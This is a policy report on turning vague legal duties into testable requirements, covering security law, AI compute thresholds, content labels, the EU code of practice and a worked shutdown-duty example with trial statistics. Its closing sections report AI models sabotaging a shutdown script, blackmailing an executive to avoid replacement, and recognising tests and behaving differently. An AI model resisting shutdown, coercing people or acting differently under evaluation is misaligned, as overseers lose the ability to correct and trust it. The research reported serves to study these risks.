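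Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. The FTC alleged, among other things, that one hotel's system from a supplier called Micros used "micros" as both the username and the password. Wyndham argued that the agency had never told companies what security the law required, but in 2015 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that the company had fair notice. Under the statute, a practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial harm that they can't avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The court thought Wyndham could have worked out that its practices might be unfair by that definition.

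The test is clear in principle but hard to apply. Suppose a $50,000 security measure cuts a company's yearly chance of a $2 million breach from 5% to 1% (invented figures). It prevents $80,000 of expected harm, so not buying it would be unreasonable. If the original chance was only 2%, it prevents $20,000 of expected harm, and the company can reasonably do without it. Nobody knows whether the chance was 5% or 2%, and the parties' experts will disagree. That uncertainty hardly mattered in the Wyndham case because the company's security was so poor.

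### The order that a court refused to enforce

An employee in the billing department of LabMD, a small medical laboratory, installed a music-sharing program that exposed a file with data on about 9,300 patients to the program's other users. The FTC brought a case against LabMD, lost before its own administrative judge, and then overruled him. It ordered LabMD to set up a comprehensive security programme "reasonably designed" to protect consumers' information (quoted in Sullivan & Cromwell's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FTC Cease and Desist Order*). The programme had to include a risk assessment, safeguards against the identified risks, and oversight of vendors.

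On 6 June 2018, a federal appeals court in Atlanta threw out the FTC's order against LabMD. In *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*, Tjoflat (2018) assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's poor security was an unfair practice, and the court did not decide whether the FTC had the authority to regulate it. The court rejected the order because it told LabMD to meet "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness" and, as Washington Legal Foundation (2018) quotes the opinion, "contains no prohibitions".

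The court's reasoning depends on how an order is enforced. If the FTC believed LabMD had broken the order, it would go to a federal judge, who could punish the company only on clear and convincing evidence. An FTC expert would testify that a reasonable programme includes some measure LabMD lacks, and LabMD's expert would testify that it doesn't. The order doesn't mention the measure, so the judge would have no basis for choosing between them. If she sided with the FTC, she would in effect be adding a term to the order and punishing LabMD for breaking it before it was added.

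The opinion also suggested that if the FTC had limited its case to the music-sharing program, it could have ordered LabMD to make sure that employees couldn't install unauthorised software. An inspector can check that by trying to install some.

The decision left the general duty of reasonable security in place. A court can still find a company careless after the fact, but it can't enforce an order that merely repeats that duty, at least in the three states this court covers. A US regulator that ordered a company to make its AI system "appropriately robust" would probably run into the same objection.

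Most of the FTC's existing data-security settlements had wording similar to the LabMD order's, according to Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018). The agency's 2019 orders instead named particular safeguards, such as yearly staff training, access controls, encryption and systems for installing software updates. In January 2020, the head of its consumer protection bureau cited the LabMD decision as one reason for the change. The court's refusal to enforce a vague order therefore helped make later orders more specific, although each one binds only the company that receives it.

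### Banning the default password

Wyndham's "micros" login was part of a much wider problem. Manufacturers used to ship thousands of identical cameras and routers with the same factory password, often "admin". In 2016 a program called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of devices by trying about sixty such logins, then used the devices to knock major websites offline.

Britain published a voluntary code of practice for connected devices in October 2018. The first of its thirteen guidelines was to have no default passwords. ETSI, the European body for telecommunications standards, turned the code into a technical specification in 2019 and a full European standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in December 2022, and its duties have applied since 29 April 2024. The password rule requires only that each device have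 its own password or let the user choose one, but it took five and a half years to go from guideline to enforceable law.

The regulations needed a few more sentences to block obvious tricks. A manufacturer can't number its passwords in sequence, and it can't use the serial number unless it scrambles the number properly. It also can't use a password that people could guess in a way "unacceptable as part of good industry practice", so an otherwise precise rule includes an open-ended standard.

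An inspector can check for shared default passwords by buying two cameras from a shop and comparing them, without a laboratory or a security expert. The fix is also cheap, since a factory only has to print a different label for each device, and no company could easily defend shared passwords in public. Few other security failures have all of these features.

Britain made only three of the code's thirteen guidelines compulsory. One bans default passwords, and it is the only one of the three that changes the product. The other two require manufacturers to publish a contact for reporting security flaws and the minimum period for which a device will receive security updates. The law doesn't set that period, so a company that publishes a promise of one month of updates has complied, much as an employer in New York complies by publishing a poor bias score.

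The ban has spread beyond Britain, though California passed its own version in 2018, a month before the British code. California's law requires connected devices to have a "reasonable" security feature, and it uses a precise test as one way to meet that duty. A device that people can log into from outside the local network passes if it has a unique password or makes the user set a new one. Oregon passed a similar law in 2019, and Australia has imposed the same three duties as Britain since March 2026. When the European Commission cited security standards for wireless devices in January 2025, it withheld the presumption of conformity from devices that let the user go without a password.

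A device that complies with the ban can still have many known security holes in its software. Supporters claim only that the ban stops one easy attack that had caused a lot of damage.

### A defence for companies that follow a framework

Ohio gave companies a different reason to adopt specific measures. Its Data Protection Act, in force since November 2018, gives a company a defence if someone sues it after a breach and claims its security was unreasonable. To use the defence, the company must have a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to one of the frameworks named in the statute. The Act doesn't require any security measures and expressly sets no minimum standard.

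The list includes the Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the ISO 27000 family of international standards, and the federal security rules for health and financial data. When a framework's publisher revises it, companies have a year to conform to the new version. The legislature therefore didn't have to write detailed standards itself, and it doesn't have to amend the law whenever the technology changes.

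How specific the resulting standard is depends on the framework. NIST's describes outcomes, such as managing who has access to which systems, but doesn't define a passing level, so two experts can disagree about whether a company conforms, and also about what "reasonably" means. The payment card industry's standard, PCI DSS, is closer to a checklist, with a minimum password length and a scan for weaknesses every three months. Ohio accepts PCI DSS only together with another framework. Nevada requires businesses that take cards to follow it, and according to Hayes, the state shields companies that meet its security requirements from liability for a breach unless they were grossly negligent.

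Utah and Connecticut passed laws like Ohio's in 2021, Iowa in 2023 and Texas, for smaller businesses, in 2025. In Connecticut and Texas, the protection covers only punitive damages. Florida's governor vetoed a broader version in 2024. Five states, including Ohio, have passed these laws in seven years, which is slow compared with breach notification, although companies like them. Consumer groups have less reason to support them, because the defence limits what victims can recover. The defence also gives companies an incentive only if they fear being sued, and many breach victims struggle to prove a loss in court.

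The approach depends on a good framework that someone else has already written. NIST published its first one in 2014, as an executive order required, and the ISO standards are older, so Ohio could simply name them.

### Where the Cyber Resilience Act stands

The EU adopted a general security duty before the standards for meeting it were finished. Its Cyber Resilience Act of October 2024 covers almost every product that contains software and connects to another device or network, from toys to operating systems. Manufacturers must ensure "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks", which resembles the AI Act's wording on robustness, and meet a list of essential requirements. As with the AI Act, harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail.

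The Act also has a notification duty, which has applied since 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller report within 72 hours. Legislators wrote these deadlines into the Act. Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

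The Commission asked the three European standards bodies for about 41 standards. Fifteen apply across products and the rest to particular kinds of product, such as routers. The original deadlines, as listed by CRA Guide, were:

- 30 August 2026 for the standard on handling vulnerabilities
- 30 October 2026 for the product-specific standards
- 30 October 2027 for standards on the security properties that products must have

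In July 2026 the Commission proposed moving the Cyber Resilience Act's (CRA) 2026 deadlines for harmonised standards back by two months, without changing the dates in the law itself (cyberresilienceact.eu, *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back*, 2026). The first standard came out on 18 November, eleven weeks after the earliest original deadline. ETSI has put 17 product-specific drafts through its approval procedure, and their comment periods closed between mid-September and mid-November (cyberresilienceact.eu, *Where the CRA stands today*).

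So far this record is better than that of the AI standards, the first of which was more than fourteen months late. The security committees had more to build on, including EN 303 645 and decades of work on testing software for known flaws. Splitting the work by product also helps, because a committee on routers can specify things that a committee on all AI systems can't. But the hardest standards, on what makes a product secure in general, aren't due until 2027.

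The timetable leaves almost no spare time at the end, because the Commission still has to cite each finished standard. It cited the AI standard on quality management 94 days after adoption. At the same speed, it would cite a standard adopted on 30 October 2027 around 1 February 2028, seven weeks after the duties begin.

Without a standard, many manufacturers would have to do extra work to justify their products' compliance themselves. Makers of products on the Act's "important" list, such as password managers and routers, could have to wait for an outside assessment. Makers of the lower-risk products on that list can assess their own products only if they follow a harmonised standard or an equivalent. Otherwise an outside body must do it, and EU countries have been able to designate those bodies only since June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act implementation*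 timeline.

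## Which specific AI requirements have spread, and why those?

AI law has a few precise rules. Several governments use the amount of computation that went into a model to decide which developers to regulate. China, the EU and Korea require labels on AI-generated content, and China specifies how tall the lettering must be. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives companies two to fifteen days to report a serious incident.

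These rules specify who must comply, what users can see, and what a company must write down and by when, but an inspector could not use any of them to determine whether an AI system is safe.

### Counting the computation

Training a model consists mostly of multiplying and adding numbers. A compute threshold is the number of these operations above which a rule applies to the model. The EU AI Act uses 10^25 (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) and California's SB 53 uses 10^26. Some accounts wrongly present this total as a speed. For example, *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the think tank CSIS of nine frameworks for governing the most capable models, describes it as operations per second.

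Developers can estimate the total number of training operations from the model or from the hardware. Suppose a model has 200 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and is trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which gives 1.8 × 10^25. If the developer used 10,000 chips for 52 days and each managed 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the hardware estimate is also about 1.8 × 10^25. That total is above the EU's threshold but less than a fifth of California's.

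Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers report both estimates, because a large difference would suggest a mistake or a false declaration. Their study for the European Commission, *Training Compute Thresholds*, also warns that no standard method exists for measuring the total across different kinds of model.

The laws differ on which computation they count. California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change by the developer. The EU's guidelines also count the computation used to generate synthetic training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. When a developer trains a smaller model on a larger model's outputs, known as distillation, the EU adds the larger model's computation to the smaller model's total, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission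 publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains.

In the EU, someone who modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Korea's guidelines also use one third, but of the model's parameters, according to Eichen in *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The two rules therefore cover different modifications.

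### The same tool with different duties

The training threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's revoked 2023 executive order, which required developers to report training runs above it. CSIS traces the thresholds in US state bills to that order, and California, New York and Illinois have enacted the same figure. Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT cited both the EU's and California's figures in its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and chose California's, which covers fewer models.

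| | EU | California | New York and Illinois | Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Other conditions | Provider can contest its status; Commission can add models below the threshold | Heavier duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Heavier duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Model must also be state of the art and able to cause widespread, serious harm |
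| Main duties | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, secure it, report incidents | Publish a safety framework and risk summaries, report incidents | Much as in California; Illinois adds a yearly outside audit | Run a risk-management programme, report incidents within 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
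| In force | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2026, with no fines for at least a year |

Details of the newer state laws come from law firms' summaries, including Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and, for penalties, DLA Piper (2026).

A company with a turnover of $20 billion could face a fine of $600 million in the EU, about 30,000 times the Korean maximum. Korea fines a company only if it ignores an order to correct the problem. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that the Korean government believed no model anywhere met all the criteria when its law took effect. Korea had copied a precise number but added two vague conditions that excluded every model. The ministry said it wanted to promote the industry more than regulate it, which suggests emulation.

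This kind of capability trigger has also spread less widely than the attention it gets would suggest. Schwab and colleagues found that only the EU and Korea use one, out of the twenty jurisdictions they mapped. The other fifteen that define general-purpose AI all rely on a written description, the kind of content the system produces, or both. According to Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the US federal government created a voluntary testing scheme in June 2026 but left the numerical threshold to the director of the National Security Agency.

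### A cheap trigger and a poor measure of danger

Erben and colleagues give several reasons to base rules on training computation. Developers have to plan and pay for a large training run, so they can estimate its computation beforehand and know the total before release. A cloud company could check the figure without seeing the model's design. Large runs are expensive, which keeps small companies out of the rules. Models trained with more computation have also generally been better at predicting text, a pattern the study illustrates with 231 language models.

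A dangerous-capability test would measure something closer to the risk, but a developer can run it only once the model exists. A rougher measure that is available earlier may be more useful for deciding which models a regulator should examine.

The link between computation and ability is weakening, though. Better training methods get the same performance from fewer operations, so a model trained with 10^25 operations today can do more than one trained with the same number three years ago. Developers also put more effort into the stage after the main training run. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the computation for its R1 model at this stage, to improve its reasoning. The EU and California both count that computation, but an operation used to practice reasoning has a different effect from one used to read text, so models with equal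 totals can be very different.

The thresholds do not count computation at run time. A reasoning model can work through a problem at length before answering, or try it many times and keep the best attempt, and the customer pays for the extra operations. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that does more computation at run time. The second model would fall below every threshold in the table. Ansari found that the EU's Act, the revoked US order and Britain's emerging rules all ignore run-time computation.

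These changes give regulators reasons both to lower the threshold and to raise it. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, since models below a fixed threshold become more capable. But regulators can examine only a limited number of models, and Crowell reports a projection that the number above 10^26 will grow from a handful in mid-2026 to about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year, so that it covers the ten to twenty most advanced models. The right direction depends on whether the regulator wants to anticipate new capabilities or cover every model that could do a certain kind of harm, and the Act doesn't settle that.

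The European Commission made a similar choice about a lower threshold, which helps decide whether a model is general-purpose. It first proposed 10^22 operations, raised this to 10^23 after a consultation, and called computation an "imperfect proxy", according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. A tenfold change within months suggests that the Commission based the number more on how many companies it wanted to cover than on any scientific finding.

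Outsiders also have few ways to check what developers declare. Ansari's companion paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), found that no regime has an independent technical way to verify reported totals or find unreported runs. Erben and colleagues list options such as cloud company records, whistleblower protection and closer scrutiny of models that perform suspiciously well for their declared size, but most of these would need new legal powers or international agreements.

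The objection from Wang and colleagues, that computation is a poor proxy for harm, is strongest where the law covers only models above the threshold. The EU can extend its rules to a smaller model that looks dangerous, but California cannot. The California statute, in AGORA's copy, directs the department that reviews the state's definition each year to favour wording that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. A test of dangerous capabilities would be hard to apply before training.

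### China's labels

China has required labels on AI-made video, images and voices since January 2023, but those rules didn't specify what the labels should look like. In March 2025 the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, and three other government bodies issued detailed labelling measures. These measures and GB 45438-2025, a mandatory national standard that specifies the labels, took effect on 1 September 2025.

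The standard requires a label that people can see or hear and another that software can read. On an image, the lettering must be at least 5% as tall as the image's shorter side, or 54 pixels on a 1,080-by-1,920 image. On a video, the label must stay on screen for at least two seconds. An audio clip can carry a spoken notice or beeps that spell "AI" in Morse code. The machine-readable label is stored in the file's metadata and identifies the company that produced the content.

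Platforms that distribute content must look for this metadata and tell users whether a post is, may be or is suspected to be AI-generated. A user can ask an AI service for a copy without the visible label, but the service must then make clear that the user is responsible for labelling it and must keep a record for at least six months.

This is a complete technical requirement because it states what to measure, how to measure it and what value passes. An inspector can check an image with any program that counts pixels.

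China wrote its labelling standard quickly. The regulator published the draft measures and the draft standard together on 14 September 2024, and the standard was final on 28 February 2025. The EU passed its AI Act first and is still waiting for most of the standards. In China, the committee that drafts cybersecurity standards works under the regulator that issued the measures, so the regulator didn't have to finish a law and then ask an independent body for a standard. The committee had also published a voluntary guide to labelling in August 2023. Companies could comment on the draft, but they couldn't postpone the rules by refusing to agree.

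China's political system is only part of the explanation. Korea, a democracy, passed its AI law at the end of 2024 and had guidelines with label formats for particular media by the time the law took effect in January 2026. Companies there can use a visible notice or a machine-readable one for most content, but realistic fakes need a notice that people can perceive, and a fake video must show a logo throughout. The guidelines are interpretive, so they don't bind companies as China's standard does. It seems to help that labels are easy to specify, since a regulator can decide how long a logo should stay on screen without knowing how likely a fake is to mislead someone.

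Labeling rules still differ between countries. China requires a label to appear for at least two seconds of a clip, while Korea requires it throughout. India proposed in October 2025 that a label should cover at least 10% of an image, then left the figure out of the final rules a few months later. Governments adopted the idea of labeling but set their own numbers or none, as they did with the thresholds in breach notification laws.

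Less is known about compliance. Large Chinese platforms, including WeChat and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, introduced labelling rules and tools as the measures took effect, and the regulator has since acted against services that left labels off. But this doesn't show what share of AI-made content carries a label. An honest company can comply cheaply, but someone who wants to deceive people can crop out the lettering and take a screenshot, which won't contain the original metadata. Platforms then have to detect the fake themselves, and the standard doesn't give them a reliable way to do it.

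### The EU asks more of a label

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect that AI produced them. Companies that publish deepfakes must also disclose them, though the duty is lighter for clearly artistic or satirical work. People must be able to find out that they are talking to a machine, unless it is obvious.

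The EU AI Act requires the marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Like Article 15's requirement of "appropriate" robustness, this doesn't specify how robust is enough. A Chinese inspector checks whether the label is on the file when it leaves the company. A European inspector would have to check whether the mark could still be detected after a user had compressed, cropped or re-recorded the file, and would need to know how much damage it should survive. For short plain text, which has no metadata and little room for a hidden pattern, researchers may have no good answer.

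The Commission began work on a voluntary code for marking and labelling in November 2025 and aimed to finish it by about June 2026. Under the first draft, from December 2025, providers would be asked to combine metadata with an invisible watermark embedded in the content, because neither is reliable alone. The duties have applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Parliament's research service, systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to start marking their output. Evidence on compliance will therefore take time to appear.

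### A code written in nine months

The Commission needed to explain the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models by the time they took effect in August 2025. Work on a code of practice to do this began on 30 September 2024, with nearly a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May, which is a short delay by European standards. Over the same months, JTC 21 missed its April deadline for the high-risk standards.

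Independent experts appointed by the Commission, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired the code's working groups and wrote the drafts. Participants could object to a passage, and hundreds did, but they had no vote. The chairs' role was close to that of the neutral party Farrell and Simcoe recommend for ending deadlocks. Companies also knew that if no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025, the Commission could write common rules itself.

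The chairs also had material to work from. Twenty leading AI companies had signed voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and several already published frameworks for managing severe risks. The code's safety and security chapter, which applies only to the most capable models, builds on that practice.

Some of it is quite specific. Companies must assess four named risks, which are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The deadline for a first incident report depends on what happened:

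- Two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's parameters
- Ten days for a death
- Fifteen days for other serious harm, for example to somebody's health

The code also expects outside evaluators in many cases, and suggests at least 20 working days as enough time for most evaluations.

The code leaves companies to decide how much risk is acceptable. Each one must define measurable risk tiers, based mostly on what the model can do, allow a safety margin, and then decide whether to proceed. One company might set its limit at a model that helps a beginner reproduce a known pathogen, and another at a model that helps an expert design a new one. Both limits are measurable, and both companies could argue that they had followed the code, although the second would release models that the first would hold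 back. The Commission can challenge a limit it finds too loose, but the code sets no numerical limit to judge it against.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, notes that no major framework defines "acceptable risk" in measurable terms. The US Environmental Protection Agency did not set a figure for the cancer risk it would normally accept until 1989, even though it could measure the harm in cancers per million people. Nobody has a comparable unit for loss of control over AI.

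### Why following the code is not enough

A company that follows the code gets less legal protection than one that follows a harmonised standard. Under Article 55 of the Act, a provider may "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance. The presumption of conformity comes from Article 40, which covers only cited harmonised standards. Schwab and colleagues point out that no such standard exists for general-purpose models.

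In a dispute, a company that followed the code could offer that as evidence, but the Commission could weigh that evidence and disagree. Signing may still bring lighter scrutiny, and a company that doesn't sign has to show that it complies in some other adequate way.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported. The Commission once had the power to give a code "general validity", which would have extended its force beyond the signatories. The Digital Omnibus removed that power in 2026 on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect.

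The code was probably easier to write because it is voluntary. A company that can decline to sign has less reason to fight over every clause than one that must comply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged it too early to assess in detail how the code and similar new rules affect what companies do.

### Five features

Compute thresholds, labels and the code share some features that robustness tests lack. Regulators can already measure what these requirements cover, and can check it cheaply using records that companies already keep. Few companies lose much, and other jurisdictions can copy a leading one. The table also includes two requirements that have not spread, the shutdown duty from California's vetoed SB 1047 and a pass mark for robustness. In the scores, "yes" counts as 1 and "partly" as a half.

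| | Measurable now | Cheap to check | Existing records | Few losers | Leader to copy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4.5 |
| Content labels | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | 3 |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No | 2 |
| Shutdown duty | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | 1 |
| Robustness pass mark | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |

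Several of these scores are debatable. Compute thresholds score only "partly" on ease of checking because a developer can easily calculate the total but an outsider can't confirm it. Labels get the same score because anyone can see a label, but unlabelled fakes are hard to find. The leader column for labels is also uncertain. China was first with a detailed standard, but the EU was drafting its own duties at the same time, and similar rules don't prove copying. India, for example, considered its own figure and didn't adopt China's.

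The shutdown duty scores low mainly because developers opposed it. CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes one.

The ranking looks tidy partly because the features were chosen after the outcomes were known. Five requirements are too few to tell which feature matters, and some features overlap, since a requirement must be measurable to be easy to check. Weighting the features equally is also arbitrary. If having few losers counted double, the order would stay the same but the gap between labels and the code would widen.

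The code fits the pattern worst. It scores 2 out of 5, yet it took only about nine months to write, and most of the leading Western developers signed it. This is partly because independent chairs could settle arguments that would have held up a committee working by consensus, and the table has no column for procedure. Leaving out the hardest number also helped. The code has not spread in the way compute thresholds have. American state laws share its emphasis on published safety frameworks, but both draw on what companies were already doing, so the code may have had little influence on those laws.

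Outside audits don't fit the table neatly either. They are expensive, and developers have resisted them. CSIS reports that New York's legislature removed a mandatory outside evaluation from its bill after fierce opposition, and that California added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. Based on the five features, the idea should have failed at that point. But *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Illinois became the third state with a law on frontier developers and the first to require a yearly independent audit. The auditor checks whether a developer complies with the law, which mainly requires it to publish a safety framework and follow it. Illinois could therefore require an audit without first deciding how safe a model has to be.

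## How should alignment researchers write a technical requirement meant for law?

From 2027, auditors in Illinois will check whether AI developers follow safety frameworks that the developers wrote themselves. To check whether a model is safe, auditors would need a requirement that includes a test. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, are among the few people able to design such a test, though a requirement needs more than a test.

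### Eight parts

Engineers already have a pattern for writing requirements, set out in the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148. Each requirement has a condition under which it holds, a subject, a modal verb such as "shall", an action, and a constraint on how the subject performs the action. Schnitzer and colleagues used this pattern to split the EU's AI Act into separate duties, and most of the duties fit it.

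A sentence can follow the grammar and still be impossible to check. "When an authorised person gives the order, the model shall stop promptly" has all five pieces, but an inspector couldn't fail a model on it. Just Security offers a more useful check, which is whether a regulator could use the rule to judge a company against something other than the company's own choices. To pass that check, a requirement has to settle eight things:

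- who is bound
- what triggers the duty
- what quantity the tester measures
- how the test runs
- what result counts as a pass
- who does the testing
- what happens after a failure
- who updates the requirement, and when

Research papers on AI safety usually give a quantity to measure and a procedure for measuring it, because a paper doesn't need the other parts of a legal requirement. Statutes tend to specify who is bound and what the penalty is. A researcher who wants a test written into law therefore has to fill in parts that her field doesn't normally discuss.

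### A worked example: the duty to stop

Legislators have tried several versions of the requirement "the model must stop when an authorised person tells it to". Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the person overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar, though the EU has postponed this duty along with its other duties for high-risk systems. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, also included a shutdown duty.

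In July 2026, Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US Congress. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could also order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm. The bill covers models that cost at least $100 million to train and sets fines of up to $20 million a day (James, *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, 2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the newly elected members arrive in January (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House*, 2026). In September, California Governor Newsom signed an executive order that asks an expert panel for new safety measures,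 and he reportedly wants a kill switch among them (Chen, *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models*, 2026).

The table sets an invented but complete version of the duty beside what exists now.

| Part | An illustrative requirement | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | The developer, and any company that runs the model on its own computers | The Kill Switch bill binds developers |
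| Trigger | Any model that cost $100 million to train; an order from a person on a register | The bill has the cost figure; lawmakers haven't agreed who may give the order |
| Measured quantity | Share of runs in which the model, or anything it started, acts more than 10 seconds after the order or interferes with it | No agreed measure |
| Test procedure | 30,000 separate situations, drawn from records of real use and unseen by the developer | Research tests only |
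| Pass mark | No failures | None |
| Who tests | A laboratory approved by the regulator | Most evaluation rules elsewhere let developers test themselves |
| After a failure | No release until the model passes a fresh test; the developer reports every attempt | The bill has daily fines |
| Updating | A named agency reviews the test every year | No test to update |

A law requiring that a model can be stopped needs to say which of two abilities it covers, because a company could pass a test of one and fail a test of the other. The first is the operator's ability to cut the model's access to computers, which works whatever the model is doing, as long as the model can't reach the switch and no copy of it is running elsewhere. The second is the model's own ability to halt on request and leave the shutdown mechanism alone. Kill-switch bills mostly concern the operator's control, while alignment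 researchers mostly study the model's behaviour. Stopping abruptly can also do damage, for instance when an agent is halfway through moving a hospital's records, so the requirement also has to describe a safe state to stop in.

The word "authorised" is just as ambiguous. The authorised party could be the user, the company that deployed the model, the developer's security team or Homeland Security. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) warns that lawmakers have left unclear who can order a shutdown, what it shuts off and when it is justified. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the federal power as one for certain emergencies, which would also need to be defined. A test for authorisation also has to include false orders, because an attacker could easily switch off a model that halts for anyone.

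A 2025 experiment shows why the procedure needs so much detail. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. The models could let that happen or edit the shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, and in 79 of 100 without that instruction. If the law let companies word the instructions themselves, a company could choose wording that produced either result.

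The consequence of a failure also matters, because it affects how hard companies look for failures. James reports that the Kill Switch bill exempts incidents that occur during red-teaming. That seems right, since a developer fined for every failure it found in its own tests would have a reason to run easy ones. The ban on release in the illustrative requirement has the same drawback, which is one argument for having someone other than the developer run the test.

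### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a model goes through n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n. In Palisade's experiment, several other companies' models never interfered with the shutdown in 100 runs when instructed to allow it, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%.

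Showing that a model fails to follow fewer than 1 in 10,000 stop orders takes about 30,000 trials with no failures. Even that failure rate may be too lax. If people gave a model a million stop orders a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 100 failures daily.

Requiring zero failures also rejects some good models. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than the target, would still fail at least once in 30,000 trials about 26% of the time. Allowing one failure would require about 47,400 trials to support the same claim. The drafter has to choose between these tests before testing starts, because adding trials after a failure until the model passes invalidates the guarantee.

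Allowing retakes similarly weakens the test. A model that fails exactly 1 time in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing by luck. A developer that ran 14 fresh tests and reported only the best one would have a 51% chance of getting that model through, so the illustrative requirement makes developers report every attempt.

The formula assumes independent trials, and AI tests often break that assumption. Running 300 situations 100 times each produces 30,000 runs, but a model that fails in a situation once tends to fail in it again. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per situation and ρ measures how alike those runs are. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the 30,000 runs count as about 2,750 independent ones, and the bound weakens from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900. If the model never fails, testers can't estimate ρ, because they have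 no failures to compare. Testing 30,000 different situations is safer but takes more work.

Checking the trial records takes more work than running the trials. If a person spent two minutes on each record, 30,000 of them would take 1,000 hours, or about half a year of full-time work. Software can do most of the checking when the failure is easy to define, such as any action after the deadline, but checking is much harder to automate for a failure like "misleads the user".

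The bound also holds only for situations like those tested. For example, thirty thousand tests in which a model stopped correctly while using office software do not support any claim about a model that runs a laboratory.

### Do alignment tests predict behaviour in use?

A crash test works because a car behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, but a language model may not. In another 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic put models in charge of a fictional company's email, where the models found out that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. When the researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the scenario was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the scenario was real and 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. The researchers didn't assign those conclusions at random,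 so something else about the runs may explain part of the gap, but a gap this large is still a serious problem for anyone writing a pass mark.

Models now recognise tests more often. *Pacing will look great in most worlds* (Iyer, 2026) collects figures from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests. In 9.6% of runs, the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed signs that it recognised a test, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In the real internal sessions on which the test was apparently modelled, the figure was 0.76%. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 33.8% of samples contained a remark about being tested.

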